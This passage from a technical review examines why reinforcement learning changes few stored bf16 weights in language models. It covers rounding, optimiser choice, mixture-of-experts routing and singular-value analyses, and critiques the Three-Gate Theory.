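These are changes per update, and R1-Zero had 10,400 updates. If each update changed a new random 0.5% of the weights, 78% of them would have changed at least once after 300 updates. For most weights to still match the base model's at the end of a long run, the updates must often change the same weights or cancel each other out, as they did in the PRIME run.

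There is some evidence from the Qwen3-30B run that updates tend to change the same weights repeatedly. In a typical weight matrix, around half of the weights changed by an update near the start had already changed in an earlier one. By the tenth step, this share had risen to roughly three-quarters. Ten steps is very short, though, and about a quarter of the changes at that point were still to new weights.

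The choice of reinforcement learning method had little effect on how many of that model's weights changed. An average update changed between 0.60% and 0.70% of the bf16 weights across all five methods tested: GRPO, two of its relatives (DAPO and GSPO), a version in which answer generation and training run at the same time, and a version for agent tasks.

### Experts that few tokens reach

Some weights in a mixture-of-experts model may stay unchanged for a reason that doesn't apply to dense models. In each mixture layer, a small component called the router sends every token to a few experts (parallel sub-networks), and each expert learns only from the tokens it receives. If the training problems are all mathematics and code, an expert that mostly handles French verse might receive almost no tokens. Its weights would then stay the same, however much the other experts' weights changed.

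Experts hold most of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model, so the effect could be large. If experts holding a fifth of all the weights were never used during training, at least 20% of the model's weights would stay unchanged.

If a layer sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, and a training step contains 512 answers of 2,000 tokens each, the average expert processes about 32,000 of the step's roughly one million tokens. An expert would need a very small share of the tokens to receive none in a whole step, let alone a whole run. Tokens aren't spread evenly, and DeepSeek mentions in its supplement that it set up extra copies of "hotspot" experts while R1-Zero generated answers, to stop the busiest ones from holding up the rest. But an expert much less busy than a hotspot can still receive plenty of tokens to learn from.

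*SparseRL-Sync* gives evidence against idle experts being the main cause of the sparsity, at least in Qwen3-30B. It tracked 3,072 expert weight matrices through ten consecutive updates. Only 14 had no changed bf16 weight in any of the ten, while 3,010 had at least one in every update. Across the whole model, only 5% to 6% of tensors had no visible change in a given update. Nearly all the sparsity is therefore inside the matrices, where a few weights change and the rest don't.

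This doesn't show what happens in experts that receive relatively few tokens. A matrix with millions of weights counts as updated if a single one of them changes, so a rarely used expert could have far fewer changes than a busy one and its matrices would still all count as updated. The near-total change in the 32-bit weights doesn't rule this out either. Adam-type optimisers, which are standard for language models, carry momentum from one step to the next, so an expert's weights can keep moving slightly after it stops receiving tokens.

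A better test would count the tokens each expert receives during training and compare that count with the share of the expert's weights that stayed unchanged. If experts that receive few tokens raise the overall unchanged share, then experts that receive many should have a share close to that of a dense model's layers, and the share should rise as token counts fall. For R1-Zero, this test would require DeepSeek's training records, or at least a large sample of R1-Zero's answers to similar problems.

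### Small changes to the router

The router raises the opposite worry, that a model's computation could change a lot while the count of changed weights barely moves. For a token with activations $h$, a typical router gives each expert $i$ a score by multiplying $h$ by a list of weights $u_i$. It keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

$$r_i = u_i \cdot h, \qquad y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i\, E_i(h)$$

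Here $E_i(h)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is its share of the mix, which the router works out from the scores.

Suppose the router selects the eight experts with the highest scores, and the eighth and ninth have scores of 2.01 and 2.00. If training raises the ninth score by 0.02, the two swap places. The token now goes through a different expert, and if the eight contribute about equally, about an eighth of the layer's output comes from weights the token didn't use before. This can happen without any change to either expert or the router, because weight changes in earlier layers alter $h$ and therefore every score. The next layer then receives different activations, which may change its selection too if its scores are close.

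In a dense model, a small enough change in the weights always makes a small change in the output, but in a mixture-of-experts model even a tiny change can make the output change abruptly if it causes the router to select different experts.

Routers are too small to noticeably affect a count over the whole model. A router that scores 256 experts from 7,000 activations has about 1.8 million weights, so sixty of them have around 108 million, less than 0.02% of the model's 671 billion. Even if every router weight differed between V3-Base and R1-Zero, the overall figure would still round to 86%.

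The swaps may often do little harm. They are most likely between experts with nearly equal scores at the bottom of the selected group, where each expert's share of the mix tends to be smallest. Two experts that score similarly on the same tokens may also process them in similar ways. Whether this is true in R1-Zero would have to be tested directly, because counting changed weights cannot show it.

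Researchers could measure changes in expert choice directly by running the same text through V3-Base and R1-Zero and recording how often the two models choose different experts for the same token in the same layer. The text must be the same because R1-Zero's long chains of thought would use different experts from ordinary web pages even if training had not changed the routers. The comparison also needs a control, because rounding alone can change which expert is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. Running V3-Base on the text twice, at two levels of numerical precision, would show how many differences to expect without any further training.

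## Training experiments on why most stored weights stay the same

There are two competing explanations for why so many weights match the base model's after reinforcement learning. Training might leave most of them unchanged because the data contains little to learn from, or it might move nearly all of them by so little that they round to the same 16-bit values as before. Experiments that vary the data, learning rate, number format and optimiser mostly support the second explanation. Rounding isn't the full explanation, though, because small movements would add up over a long run if they kept going in the same direction.

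### The case for familiar training data

Mukherjee and colleagues favour the first explanation. In their PRIME run, about 72% of weights matched the starting model at every saved checkpoint, and the paper describes these weights as untouched throughout training. It describes the 8% that changed and then changed back as weights whose gradients cancelled out. (A weight's gradient gives the direction in which moving that weight would improve the training objective, and how steeply.)

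The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO, with and without two restraints that keep a model near its starting point: the KL penalty and gradient clipping, which caps the overall size of the gradient. The share of unchanged weights was 69.8% with the KL penalty and 68.8% without it, so the restraints explain almost none of the sparsity. Earlier SFT isn't necessary for the sparsity either, because R1-Zero skipped SFT and most of its weights still didn't change.

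The training data seemed to matter much more. The paper compares models trained on text close to what they would have written themselves with models trained on less familiar text:

| Trained model | Training | Close to the model's own text? | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on its own correct answers (rejection sampling) | Yes | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RAFT++, which repeats that process in rounds | Yes | 69.4% |
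| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO, after SFT had made the data familiar | Yes | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary SFT | No | 6.8% |
| Zephyr-7b-beta | DPO on unfamiliar data | No | 7.7% |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that familiar data is a primary reason for the sparsity. Their intuition is that a model already gives such text a high probability, so its weights need little change.

The first row is the most informative. It describes SFT, with no reinforcement learning, and yet more than nine in ten weights stayed the same. Imitating examples therefore doesn't have to change most of a model's weights. The last row makes the opposite point about preference training, which can change nearly all of them. (The paper's text gives 6.8% for Zephyr where its table has 7.7%, which makes no difference to the argument.)

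The comparison was not fully controlled, as the paper partly acknowledges, because fully controlled experiments were too expensive and some of the models came from other developers. Those models can differ in learning rate and training length as well as data. In Piskorz and colleagues' more controlled distillation runs, the learning rate affected the count far more than the source of the text did. Familiar data may well help keep weights unchanged, but the gap between 91% and 7% is too large to attribute to data alone.

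### Gradients reach nearly every weight

If training called for no change to most weights, their gradients should be zero. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky measured the gradients. They trained five instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights each, on competition mathematics. Each run used GRPO for 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003, with no KL penalty.

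About 99% of the gradients were non-zero at each step across the models and learning rates tested. Yet a typical update left about 99% of the weights with exactly the same bf16 value. (One passage in the appendix gives about 97%, but the main results and the other appendices support the higher figure.) This agrees with *SparseRL-Sync*, where a single update changed nearly every 32-bit weight but hardly any bf16 weight.

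Mukherjee and colleagues inferred which weights had received non-zero updates by comparing saved checkpoints, without measuring gradients. Comparing checkpoints can't distinguish a weight whose gradient was always zero from one that moved too little for the change to show. Miahi and Belilovsky used different models and a different algorithm, so they haven't shown that PRIME's gradients were non-zero too. But it would be odd if PRIME were an exception, and the 72% figure doesn't suggest that it is.

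### How rounding hides an update

The size of an update depends on the optimiser as well as the gradient. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight: $m$, of its recent gradients, and $v$, of their squares. Leaving out some corrections for the first few steps, it moves the weight by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is steady, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are about equal in size and the weight moves by about $\eta$. Doubling every gradient would double both, so the movement would stay the same. A small gradient therefore doesn't mean a small Adam update, unless it is close to $\epsilon$.

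Near 0.02, adjacent bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so any number within about 0.00006 of one of them rounds to it. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a full-sized update moves a weight about a twentieth of that 0.00006. A weight that starts in the middle of its rounding interval therefore needs about 20 such updates in the same direction before its stored value changes.

Most weights start in the middle of their rounding interval, because when a training program loads a bf16 model and makes a 32-bit working copy, the copy begins exactly on the bf16 values. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower a weight, the weight would need about $20^2 = 400$ updates on average to reach the edge of the interval, as many as in the entire run in these experiments.

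A weight of 0.0005, by contrast, is less than 0.000004 from the nearest storable values, so a single full-sized update is enough to change it. Miahi and Belilovsky put the dividing line at about $256\eta$, or 0.00077 at this learning rate. In the five models they examined, between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights were larger than that. Based on size alone, we would expect roughly 95% to 98% of weights to stay unchanged in one step.

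The measured share is even higher, at about 99%. The paper suggests that gradients which keep changing sign make $m$ small relative to $\sqrt{v}$, so many updates are smaller than the learning rate. Adam's updates could also be larger than the learning rate, up to a derived limit of ten times with the settings used here. In an artificial worst case, a long run of near-zero gradients followed by large ones, they reached only 6.57 times.

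It is unclear whether the paper's main runs kept 32-bit copies of the weights. The body of the paper describes 32-bit working copies in which small updates accumulate, but an appendix calls the same results "pure BF16". In pure bf16 training, any update too small to store is lost, so the weight of 0.02 in the example would never change, however many times training pushed it up by 0.000003. The per-step finding holds either way. In a separate run of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that definitely kept 32-bit copies, more than 99.4% of the bf16 weights were unchanged at each step.

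### From one step to a whole run

Training can leave 99% of the weights unchanged at each step and still produce a finished model in which 20% or even 60% have changed, if the updates accumulate. They do accumulate, but much more slowly than the per-step figure might suggest.

Suppose that each step changed a random 1% of the weights, independently of the steps before. The share that had changed at least once after eight steps would be

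$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 7.7\%$$

But when Miahi and Belilovsky compared models eight steps apart, fewer than 2% of the bf16 weights differed. Over 32 steps, about 3% differed, while the random model predicts about 27%. Even if the assumed rate is lowered to 0.5% per step, the model predicts 3.9% after eight steps, which is still too high. So the changes must recur in the same weights, or reverse, or both.

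Rounding makes both likely. The smallest weights can change at almost every step because the stored values around them are so close together. A larger weight near the boundary between two stored values can flip back and forth between them with each small update. If the runs did use pure bf16, recurrence would be almost inevitable, because only the small weights could change. There is also evidence from other runs. *SparseRL-Sync* found that updates increasingly changed weights that earlier updates had changed, and in PRIME 8% of weights returned to their starting values.

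In the *PRISM* runs, the share of changed weights grew about fourfold while the number of training steps grew 48-fold, which suggests that most weights did not move steadily in one direction. For small movements, the number of weights that show a change is roughly proportional to the distance moved. That distance would grow in proportion to the number of steps under a steady push in one direction, and with the square root of the number of steps under random pushes. The square root of 48 is about 7, so the changed share grew even more slowly than random pushes of constant size would produce. A falling learning rate or shrinking updates could also have slowed the growth.

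The phrase "never updated" is therefore misleading. These weights had probably moved in the 32-bit copy. There were also only 21 checkpoints from a run of a few hundred steps, so some of the bf16 values may have changed and changed back between one checkpoint and the next.

### Raising the learning rate or the precision

If rounding hides small updates, larger updates should change more of the stored weights. *The Path Not Taken* tested this by raising the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. The paper presents this result as a direct challenge to the idea that sparsity comes from zero gradients.

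Miahi and Belilovsky found the same relationship when they varied the learning rate. The start of each run was another test, because the learning rate rose from near zero to 0.000003 over the first 20 steps. The share of unchanged weights fell from near 100% to about 98% over those steps, then recovered to between 99% and 99.5% over the next 20 to 30 steps, although the learning rate stayed constant. They attribute the recovery to Adam's two averages, because $m$ responds to growing gradients faster than $v$ does, which temporarily makes the updates larger. The unchanged share therefore depends strongly on the learning rate, but also on recent gradients.

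Reinforcement learning runs tend to have high sparsity partly because training becomes unstable at high learning rates. In these experiments, that happened above about 0.000005. SFT can use much higher rates, and the large SFT stage in DeepSeek-R1's training began at 0.00005, about 17 times the rate of the GRPO runs here. At that rate, the dividing line of $256\eta$ rises to about 0.013. The median weight magnitude in the five models was between 0.010 and 0.018, so a single full-sized update could change the stored value of roughly half the weights.

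Differences in learning rate could therefore explain much of the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning in published models, and the exceptions to it. Testing this on released checkpoints would require knowing the training settings their developers used.

Higher precision should reveal the hidden updates too. According to *The Path Not Taken*, Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the sparsity vanished with 32-bit storage, and that performance on the task didn't improve. The lack of improvement suggests that rounding away the small changes had harmed the model little, at least on that task.

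*The Path Not Taken* nevertheless argues that precision can't be the whole explanation. Its training software kept the optimiser's averages and accumulated gradients in 32 bits, so small but persistent updates to a weight should eventually add up to a visible change. On this view, training must systematically favour changing some weights over others, and the paper attributes this preference to the geometry of the pretrained weight matrices.

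Rounding can hide one small update to a weight, but not hundreds in the same direction, so the first half of the argument is right. However, if the updates to a weight mostly cancel, it will stay within its rounding interval wherever it is in the network, so the argument doesn't show that training must favour particular weights. Showing that training favours certain regions would require evidence of where the changes occur, which the total count doesn't include.

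### Replacing Adam with plain SGD

*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the Adam optimiser with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest alternative. SGD multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight, without the running averages that Adam keeps. Researchers have generally found SGD poor at training large language models, but in these experiments it performed about as well as AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers use.

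The paper also tested two optimisers that each keep half of AdamW. RMSProp divides by $\sqrt{v}$ but has no momentum, meaning that it uses the latest gradient in place of the average $m$. SGD with momentum does the opposite. In these results from GRPO training on mathematics, the accuracy column is Qwen3-8B's mean score over six benchmarks, with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens:

| Optimiser | Uses momentum | Divides by $\sqrt{v}$ | Unchanged, Qwen3-8B | Unchanged, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
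|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Yes | Yes | 91.30% | 91.09% | 69.5% |
| RMSProp | No | Yes | 86.47% | 86.43% | 71.1% |
| SGD with momentum | Yes | No | 99.99% | 99.94% | 67.3% |
| SGD | No | No | 99.99% | 99.94% | 70.0% |

SGD changed about 0.01% of Qwen3-8B's weights, fewer than a million out of 8 billion, while AdamW changed nearly 9%. The figure of fewer than 0.02% in the paper's abstract applies to the sparsest runs, and elsewhere the paper gives a range of 0.02% to 0.46%. SGD's updates also stayed sparse in longer training. After 500 steps on puzzles that became harder as the model improved, SGD had changed 0.16% of Qwen3-1.7B's weights and AdamW 13.3%.

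In the table, the two optimisers that divide by $\sqrt{v}$ changed many more stored weights than the others, which suggests that this division causes the difference. Suppose two weights of 0.02 have steady gradients of 0.0000001 and 0.00001. Adam moves both by about the learning rate, because it divides each gradient by its own typical size. SGD moves the second a hundred times as far as the first, so a learning rate that lets it change the second weight's stored value can leave the first weight's update far below the rounding threshold. The table's results fit the conjecture in *Do We Need Adam?* that Adam makes small updates large enough to survive rounding.

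SGD needed a much larger learning rate than AdamW in these experiments, so a low learning rate isn't a universal recipe for sparse changes. The $256\eta$ rule assumes that each update is about as large as the learning rate, which is reasonable only for Adam and similar optimisers. Miahi and Belilovsky had warned that their analysis might not apply to SGD, which they hadn't tested.

Two of the six benchmarks are AIME sets with 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and differences of one or two points in mean accuracy are well within chance. The main table also omits the models' scores before training. Qwen3-8B could already reason, so readers can't judge from equal final scores how much it improved with either optimiser. The learning curves for Qwen3-1.7B are more helpful because they show SGD matching or passing AdamW by the end of training.

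The counts use the fixed tolerance of 0.00001, which can miss real bf16 changes in small weights. SGD may therefore have changed more than 0.01% of Qwen3-8B's stored values.

The number of changed weights seems to be a poor measure of learning. Two runs on the same problems ended with similar accuracy, although the AdamW run changed hundreds of times as many weights as the other. Most of AdamW's changes probably aren't necessary for the improvement.

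The 2026 paper also revises the explanation of sparsity that its main authors gave in 2025. It attributes the observed sparsity to many near-zero updates that rounding suppresses, and states that gradients would very probably not be sparse with unlimited numerical precision. In the 2025 paper, Mukherjee and colleagues had used limited precision to justify their counting tolerance, but they looked for causes mainly in the data and the training method. Both sides of the zero-gradient dispute now agree that rounding is part of the explanation.

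### Updates that cancel out

Another measurement in *Do We Need Adam?* may help explain why small updates don't simply build up. The paper compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The similarity was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in reinforcement learning.

Successive updates in that SFT run pushed the weights in almost exactly the same direction, so they would soon add up to visible changes, while those in the reinforcement learning run would mostly cancel. The SFT figure is surprisingly high for gradients computed from different batches of text, and one pair of runs isn't enough to establish a general difference. But the direction of the result fits the slow growth in the share of weights that changed in *PRISM* and the weights in PRIME that changed back.

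RMSProp's results fit as well. AdamW averages recent gradients before each update, so pushes in opposite directions partly cancel before they reach the weight. RMSProp applies each one at full strength, and it changed about 13.5% of the weights where AdamW changed about 9%. (A difference in learning rate could have the same effect.)

Cancellation would also give familiar data a role that doesn't depend on zero gradients. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that a model gives to an answer $y$. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, whatever the weights are, so

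$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla\sum_y \pi(y) = 0$$

The left side is the average gradient from training a model to imitate its own unfiltered answers. Each answer produces a non-zero gradient, but the gradients average to zero over many answers. Keeping or rewarding only the correct answers makes the average non-zero, which moves the weights towards producing correct answers. This average can be small compared with the variation between batches. The gradients from another writer's text do not average to zero in this way, so training on it can keep moving the weights towards that writer's habits.

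This would explain why 91.2% of the weights stayed the same in the rejection-sampling model, which was trained only on its own correct answers. It remains a conjecture, because testing it would require SFT runs on both kinds of text at the same learning rate and a record of how often each weight's updates reversed.

Miahi and Belilovsky ran a weaker test of the data explanation by training the model on answers from earlier versions of itself. Even when they generated new answers only once every 32 steps, more than 98.5% of the bf16 weights were unchanged per step. But the model's text changes very little over 31 updates, so we can't infer much from this result about training on a different model's text.

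### What an unchanged weight can mean

If training began from the bf16 file and an exact comparison finds a weight unchanged, the weight finished close to where it started. For example, a weight of 0.02 must have finished within about 0.00006, or 0.3%, of its original value. The comparison does not show how far the weight moved during training. Mukherjee and colleagues use a fixed tolerance instead of an exact comparison, which allows larger relative movements in small weights.

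Updates too small to change a stored bf16 weight can still matter later in training, because they can add up to a change that is large enough. Miahi and Belilovsky trained models on four GPUs in one machine, each of which updated its own copy of the weights. In each round, the GPUs exchanged only the changes large enough to alter a bf16 value, about 4% to 5% of the total. Each GPU saved its remaining changes and added them to its next round. Learning sometimes lagged at first, as they expected while the small changes were accumulating, and then caught up with a version that exchanged everything. The comparison didn't include a version that discarded the small changes, so it doesn't show how much they contributed.

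Changes that exist only in the 32-bit copy do not affect the output of the bf16 model. They did not affect its answers during training either, because the model computed each answer with its rounded weights. As with R1-Zero's FP8 files, the released model's new behaviour must come from the stored values that differ from the base model's.

Unchanged weights can still be essential to the reasoning model's behaviour. They hold what the model learned in pretraining, which the reasoning model may depend on at every step. Their effect may also change, because the changed weights in earlier layers alter the activations they multiply.

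## Where in the weight matrices the changes fall

Rounding can explain why most stored weights stay the same, but not why some positions change and others don't. *The Path Not Taken* argues that reinforcement learning largely avoids changing the parts of each weight matrix that matter most to the base model, while SFT concentrates its changes there. If so, this would help explain how a model can learn to reason and still stay close to its base. Testing the claim requires a way to rank the parts of a matrix by importance, and researchers mostly use singular value decomposition.

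### Singular values and principal directions

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. Singular value decomposition splits this operation into separate channels:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Channel $i$ picks out the part of the input that lies along direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and sends it out along direction $u_i$. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

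The matrix maps (1, 1) to (4, 4) and (1, −1) to (2, −2), so its singular values are 4 and 2, and its singular directions are the two diagonals. Each output direction equals its input direction in this matrix, which isn't true in general. The principal directions are those with the largest singular values, here (1, 1). A matrix in a language model has hundreds or thousands of singular values, so researchers usually take the top $k$ and study the leading subspace, which is the space their directions span.

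Changing entries by the same amount can affect this structure in different ways. Adding 0.1 to all four entries raises the larger singular value from 4 to 4.2 without changing either direction. Adding 0.1 to the top-left entry and subtracting 0.1 from the bottom-right one barely changes the singular values, to 4.005 and 1.995, but rotates the principal direction by about 2.9 degrees.

### How far the directions and singular values move

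*The Path Not Taken* compares base and trained weights in three settings: a Qwen3-8B pipeline with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, the long ProRL run on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the two UniReason models made from Qwen3-14B-Base. It measures rotation by the angles between the old and new leading subspaces, and drift by the total change in the singular values relative to their original size. In all three settings, reinforcement learning rotated the leading subspaces only slightly and barely changed the singular values, while SFT changed both much more. The matched UniReason pair is again the best-controlled comparison.

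Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ISO*, a follow-up with the same first author. They found that the ProRL run moved the singular values by about 0.01% of the overall size of each matrix. On average, this movement made up about 2% of the total weight change, compared with 32% for the SFT that had produced the distilled model. In a separate run on Qwen3-4B-Base, the average was about 1.6% across checkpoints taken every ten updates, so the singular values had not moved far and then returned during that run. Reinforcement learning changed these matrices almost entirely through small rotations.

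These percentages look like strong evidence that reinforcement learning protects the singular values, but a random change would do about the same. A square matrix with 2,560 rows has 6.6 million weights and only 2,560 singular values. If a small change points in a random direction, on average 1/2,560 of its squared size goes into the singular values, or about 2% of its length. Zhu and colleagues correct for this by dividing the measured share by the share expected from a random change:

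$$\kappa = \frac{d_{\text{out}}\,d_{\text{in}}}{q}\cdot\frac{\|\text{diag}(U_0^\top \Delta W\, V_0)\|^2}{\|\Delta W\|^2}$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the weight difference, $U_0$ and $V_0$ hold the base matrix's output and input directions, and $q$ is the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions. A value of 1 is expected by chance, and a value far below 1 would mean that training avoids changing the singular values. The averages for different types of matrix were between 1.02 and 1.35 for the ProRL run and between 89 and 1,364 for the earlier SFT stage.

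So SFT is the unusual case here, and Zhu and colleagues accept that their measure reveals no strong tendency of reinforcement learning to spare the singular values. Reinforcement learning does leave them nearly unchanged, but a $\kappa$ of 1 to 3 gives no reason to think that training was sparing them. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) blurs this distinction by citing values in that range as a sign that the singular values are nearly unchanged.

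More direct tests by Zhu and colleagues show that, in the models they used, the useful learning is in the rotation of the singular vectors rather than in the small changes to the singular values. When they put the base model's singular values back into the ProRL model and kept its new singular vectors, most of the improvement survived. Combining the new singular values with the base model's vectors didn't produce comparable gains. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base twice, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 29.4% with the singular values fixed and 29.6% with them free to change.

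Both the input and the output directions have to move. For a vision-language model trained in two stages of reinforcement learning, the team tried to rebuild the change while holding parts of the original structure fixed. Keeping the original singular values and letting both sets of directions move left a median of 1.8% of the change unexplained. Keeping the original output or input subspace left 45% or 42%, and keeping both left 87%, even though the rest of the matrix could be refitted freely. (These reconstructions have different amounts of freedom, so the percentages don't rank them fairly as explanations.)

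The weight difference is also a matrix, with its own singular values. Mukherjee and colleagues found that its rank, the number of singular values that aren't zero, averaged 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum in four models. They infer that the changes span nearly the whole space available to each matrix. But a tiny singular value adds as much to the rank as a huge one, and rounding errors scattered over a matrix would be enough to make nearly all of them non-zero. *GeoRA* (2026) compared the sizes of the singular values and found that a few large ones dominate. The singular values of random noise were much more even in size, whether the noise covered all the weights or only a sparse selection. The changes are therefore far from random overall, even if they affect the base matrix's singular values about as much as random changes would.

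### Large weights and small weights

To find out which individual weights change, *The Path Not Taken* rebuilds each base matrix using only its leading singular values and directions. It calls the largest entries in this reconstruction "principal weights" and calculates what share of the changed weights are principal. If half of a matrix's weights are principal and training changes weights at random, the share should be 50%.

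In layer after layer, the overlap between principal weights and changed weights was lower than chance would predict. Changes were more common than chance would predict among the smallest weights of the original matrix. Some weights are both principal and small, and excluding them reduced the overlap between principal and changed weights further. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning avoids principal weights.

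A simpler explanation could be that bf16 rounding hides changes in large weights that would show up in small ones. Suppose training starts from bf16 values and moves every weight in a matrix by exactly 0.00003. Every weight with magnitude below about 0.008 will change in the saved file, and no larger weight will. Principal weights tend to be large, so they would appear unchanged even though they moved as far as the rest.

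*The Path Not Taken* acknowledges that small updates change small weights more easily, but its chance baselines ignore weight size. Comparing principal and non-principal weights of the same size would be fairer, and measuring changes in the 32-bit training copy would be better still. Without one of these controls, the below-chance overlap is weak evidence of steering.

### Do separate runs change the same weights?

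If the base model determines where changes fall, separate runs from one base should change many of the same weights. *The Path Not Taken* checked this in five models trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different data and methods. Its measure is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights that two runs both changed divided by the number that at least one of them changed. If the runs change shares $p$ and $q$ of the weights independently, the expected overlap is

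$$\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

In the network's thirteenth block, the average overlap was between 0.55 and 0.60 for all seven types of weight matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. For the query matrix, which helps decide which earlier tokens the model attends to, the overlap was 0.58 and the chance value was 0.43. If each run changed 60% of that matrix, about 73% of the weights changed in one run had also changed in another, modestly more than the 60% expected by chance. Two of the five models are successive versions of ProRL, so they may not be fully independent, which could inflate the average overlap a little.

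Mukherjee and colleagues use a one-sided measure, the share of one run's changed weights that another run also changed:

| What differed between runs A and B | A's changes also in B | By chance | B's changes also in A | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% | 36.7% | 60.6% | 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7% | 14.6% | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% | 23.0% | 33.2% | 12.9% |

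The two directions can differ a lot when one run changes many more weights than the other. In the training data comparison, run A changed 36.7% of the weights and run B changed 14.6%, and 9.8% of all weights changed in both. All three comparisons involve DPO, and the last is between a DPO run and a PRIME run. None is between two runs of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

When two runs used the same base model, data and algorithm but different seeds, about 40% of the weights that changed in one run did not change in the other. This limits how far the base model can determine which weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the shared structure as partially transferable, which seems fair.

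Weight size could also produce much of this overlap. Suppose each weight in the smaller half of a matrix has a 90% chance of changing in any run, and each weight in the larger half has a 30% chance. Each run would then change about 60% of the weights, and two independent runs would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.60, slightly above the measured 0.58. The 90% and 30% are invented, so this doesn't prove that size is the cause, but it shows that an overlap of 0.58 can arise without any steering by the principal directions.

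The changes also form a consistent pattern inside the matrices. *The Path Not Taken* mapped which weights changed in most of the five runs and found stripes, with whole rows standing out in the query, key and value matrices of the attention layers and whole columns in the attention output matrix. In a further run, the stripes were present after 240 updates, and the same rows and columns still stood out after 1,200. Llama and Mistral models had similar stripes. Some rows might stand out because they contain smaller weights or because they receive larger or steadier updates, and a map of changed positions can't show which.

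### The Three-Gate Theory

*The Path Not Taken* explains these patterns with its Three-Gate Theory, in which a limit on each training step, the shape of the pretrained network, and numerical rounding act in sequence.

Gate I is a limit on how far one update can move the model's output probabilities. The argument starts from an idealised target that takes the model's current answers $y$ and gives more weight to those with a higher reward $R$:

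$$\tilde q(y) \propto q(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Here $q$ is the reference distribution of answers, and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. If an update fits the model to this target, the KL divergence between the new and old models is at most about the divergence between the target and the old model. Call this limit $K$. The size of the weight change $\Delta$ then satisfies

$$\|\Delta\| \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

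to a close approximation, where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature in the directions that the update uses. Curvature here means how sharply the model's probabilities respond to a change in the weights.

The proof assumes smooth probabilities, a curvature above zero and a target close to the current model. The last assumption is doubtful when $\beta$ is small. With rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 0.001$, the KL coefficient used to train R1-Zero, the target puts nearly all its probability on correct answers. For a question that the model gets right a quarter of the time, the target's KL divergence from the model is about 1.4, so the two aren't close. For methods with no KL penalty, the theory assumes that clipping keeps every probability ratio within its range, but clipping only removes the incentive to push a ratio past the limit.

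Individual updates are certainly small, but the learning rate is a sufficient reason for that, in SFT as well as in reinforcement learning.

Gate II concerns where the limited change goes. Standard results on matrices give limits on how far a change $\Delta W$ can rotate the leading subspace and shift each singular value:

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}}, \qquad |\sigma_k^{\text{new}} - \sigma_k| \le \|\Delta W\|_2$$

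The norm $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the largest singular value of the change. In the small example above, the change that turned the principal direction had a norm of 0.1, and the gap between the singular values was 2. So $\sin\theta$ can be at most 0.05, which limits the rotation to 2.87 degrees. The actual rotation was 2.86 degrees.

These limits are sound, but they hold for any small change, in any direction and from any training method. They imply that small updates rotate the leading subspaces only slightly, but they don't show that reinforcement learning steers updates away from those subspaces. Each limit also applies to a single update, so over 3,000 updates the total change they allow can be 3,000 times as large.

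Gate II adds the hypothesis that updates are steered toward directions of low curvature. *The Path Not Taken* doesn't measure curvature, because doing so takes too much computation for models that write long chains of thought. It uses principal weights as a proxy, citing earlier experiments in which disturbing those weights sharply reduced reasoning performance. The evidence for Gate II therefore depends on updates overlapping with principal weights less than chance would predict, and differences in weight size could also produce that result.

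Gate III is bf16 rounding, which the theory treats as an amplifier that makes an existing preference visible. But rounding hides larger changes in large weights than in small ones, so it can also make a preference appear where none exists.

### Scrambling two layers

The theory's strongest test is an intervention. The researchers took Qwen3-4B-Base and rearranged the attention weights in two layers without changing what the network computes. In both layers they multiplied the value matrix and the attention output matrix by the same rotation $R$. The two rotations cancel when the network runs:

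$$(W_V R)(W_O R)^\top = W_V R R^\top W_O^\top = W_V W_O^\top$$

They also shuffled layer 20's attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They then trained the scrambled model and compared the positions of its changed weights with those from a run on the original model. The overlap fell to the level expected by chance in the two scrambled layers, but in all the others it stayed as high as it was between two ordinary runs.

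This is good evidence that the pattern comes from how the base model's weights are arranged. The scrambled model computed the same function as the original, so neither the data nor the model's initial behaviour can explain the difference. The architecture alone, by always making certain rows change more, can't explain it either.

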